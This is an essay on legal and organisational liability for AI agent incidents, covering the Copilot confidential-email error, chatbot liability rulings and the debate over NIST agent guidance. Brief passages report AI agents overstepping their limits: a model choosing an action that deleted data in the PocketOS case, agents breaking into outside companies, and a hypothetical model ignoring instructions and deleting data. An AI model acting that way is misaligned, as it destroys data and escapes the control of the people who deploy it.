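At least five parties could be responsible when an agent causes harm: the company that uses it, the business leader who approved it, the security chief, the vendor and the developer of the model. The Copilot incident is a useful test case because Microsoft admitted that a coding error made Copilot ignore customers' rules on confidential emails.

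Microsoft is clearly responsible for the error, because only it could see and repair the code, and its customers had set their rules correctly. Under EU and UK data protection law, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer must follow the customer's documented instructions. Microsoft's standard data protection terms count how a customer configures Microsoft's products as part of those instructions, so a company could argue that Microsoft had processed emails against its instructions. But the company would struggle to claim much compensation, because the summaries apparently went only to people already entitled to read the messages.

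If the fault had been worse and a summary had reached the wrong client, the people harmed could still have held the company responsible, because it chose the product and gave it access to their information. The company could then have sought the money from its vendor, but software contracts often cap such claims. If the cap were one year's fees, a company paying $30 a month for each of 1,000 employees could recover at most $360,000, or about 7% of a $5 million loss.

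Courts and lawmakers have been unsympathetic to the defence that the software acted by itself. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because its website chatbot had given the customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether they caused the harm or were at fault.

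A company may also have to honour a deal its agent was not supposed to make. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The invoice agent in OpenAI's example, which renews a subscription, could therefore leave its company with a valid contract.

One view is that, within a company, the person who approved an agent's use should answer for it. The commentator Surace told Enterprise Security Tech that every agent should have a human owner, and that someone should approve what it can do and which systems it can reach. For Copilot, the business leader should answer for letting it search mailboxes that held confidential messages and for considering what would happen if the block failed, but could not have been expected to find an error in Microsoft's code.

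The security chief was responsible for checking whether the control worked. If security staff had run the Office365ITPros specialist's labelled-email test every week, they would have found the fault after three and a half days on average, assuming it began at a random point in the week. They could then have switched Copilot off for staff who handle sensitive mail while Microsoft prepared the fix, which took about three weeks from the first customer reports.

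But security chiefs can do this only if they have the authority to stop a product that other departments like. If a business leader can overrule them, that leader should also be responsible for the consequences.

The model's developer has the weakest connection to this incident. The error was in the software that decided which emails to process, so a better model would probably still have summarised the same messages, only more accurately. The developer would bear more responsibility if, for example, a model ignored a clear instruction and deleted data, or if the developer had hidden a known weakness. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do.

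| Who | What they should answer for in the Copilot case |
|---|---|
| The company using it | Any harm to its own customers, employees or partners |
| The business leader | Letting Copilot search sensitive mailboxes |
| The security chief | Testing whether the block worked, and responding when it failed |
| The vendor | The coding error, the time taken to fix it and telling customers |
| The model's developer | Little, unless the model itself had contributed |

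The division of responsibility would depend on the facts. In the PocketOS case, the model itself selected the action that led to the deletion, so the model's developer would have more to explain.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

One criticism is that companies can ignore guidance. A commenter from the software company Atsign wrote under NIST's August post that teams adopt weak practices because they are the fastest way to get an agent working, and added, "You do not fix that with guidance." The comment also promoted Atsign's own product, but the point is sound. Replit's customers became safer when the company separated their test databases from their live ones by default, rather than as a result of government guidance.

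Guidance can still gain force over time. Pillsbury expects NIST's work on agents to influence what buyers demand of suppliers, and possibly what regulators expect. NIST published its cybersecurity framework as voluntary advice in 2014, and a 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use it. Ohio gives companies a defence against some data breach claims if their security reasonably follows a recognised framework such as NIST's. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to keep records that show how they reduced the risks of their agents. A court or regulator may ask for these records after an incident.

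Slow guidance is a bigger problem. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that industry groups told NIST governance would struggle to keep pace with agents. They want NIST to publish early and revise often. Between NIST's call for comments in February and its talk in November, attackers compromised LiteLLM's releases twice, and agents from four AI developers broke into outside companies. A finished practice guide might not have prevented any of these incidents, but companies were connecting agents to their systems throughout that time, and they will have to pay to replace each badly designed connection.

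Critics also worry that suppliers will write the rules to suit themselves. NIST relies on industry for comments and for the products it would use in its demonstration, and large vendors can spend more time on both than their customers can. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) warns that compliance costs burden smaller firms more. A rule that every agent needs a certificate, a policy service and continuous monitoring might therefore protect large suppliers from competition as well as customers from attack.

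Still, vendors' involvement does not prove that they control the result. They have to build whatever the standards describe, and their engineers know which designs fail. The Five Eyes agencies also advised companies to keep agents away from sensitive work, which vendors would not welcome. NIST could make undue influence easier to spot by explaining which suggestions it rejected and why.

The main reply to all three criticisms is that companies already have legal duties. A company has the same duty to protect personal data whether the data leaks through an agent or a badly configured server. New rules could do harm if they let a company meet formal requirements for its agents while neglecting its other systems. This reply is convincing about who must answer to outsiders, which in most cases is the company that used the agent.

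It is less convincing on prevention. Liability law usually applies after somebody has suffered a loss, noticed it and traced the cause, but with agent incidents, the loss often goes unnoticed or its cause is never traced. Some losses also fall outside the strictest rules. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability law treats software as a product and lets people claim for certain kinds of harm without proving that the maker was careless. It does not compensate businesses, so a company in PocketOS's position would still have to rely on its contract.

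Existing law also leaves a gap in reporting. Companies must report many leaks of personal data, and banks must report serious disruptions, but an agent can exceed its authority without causing either. None of the rules or guidance described here requires companies to publish how many agents they run and how often those agents exceed their authority.
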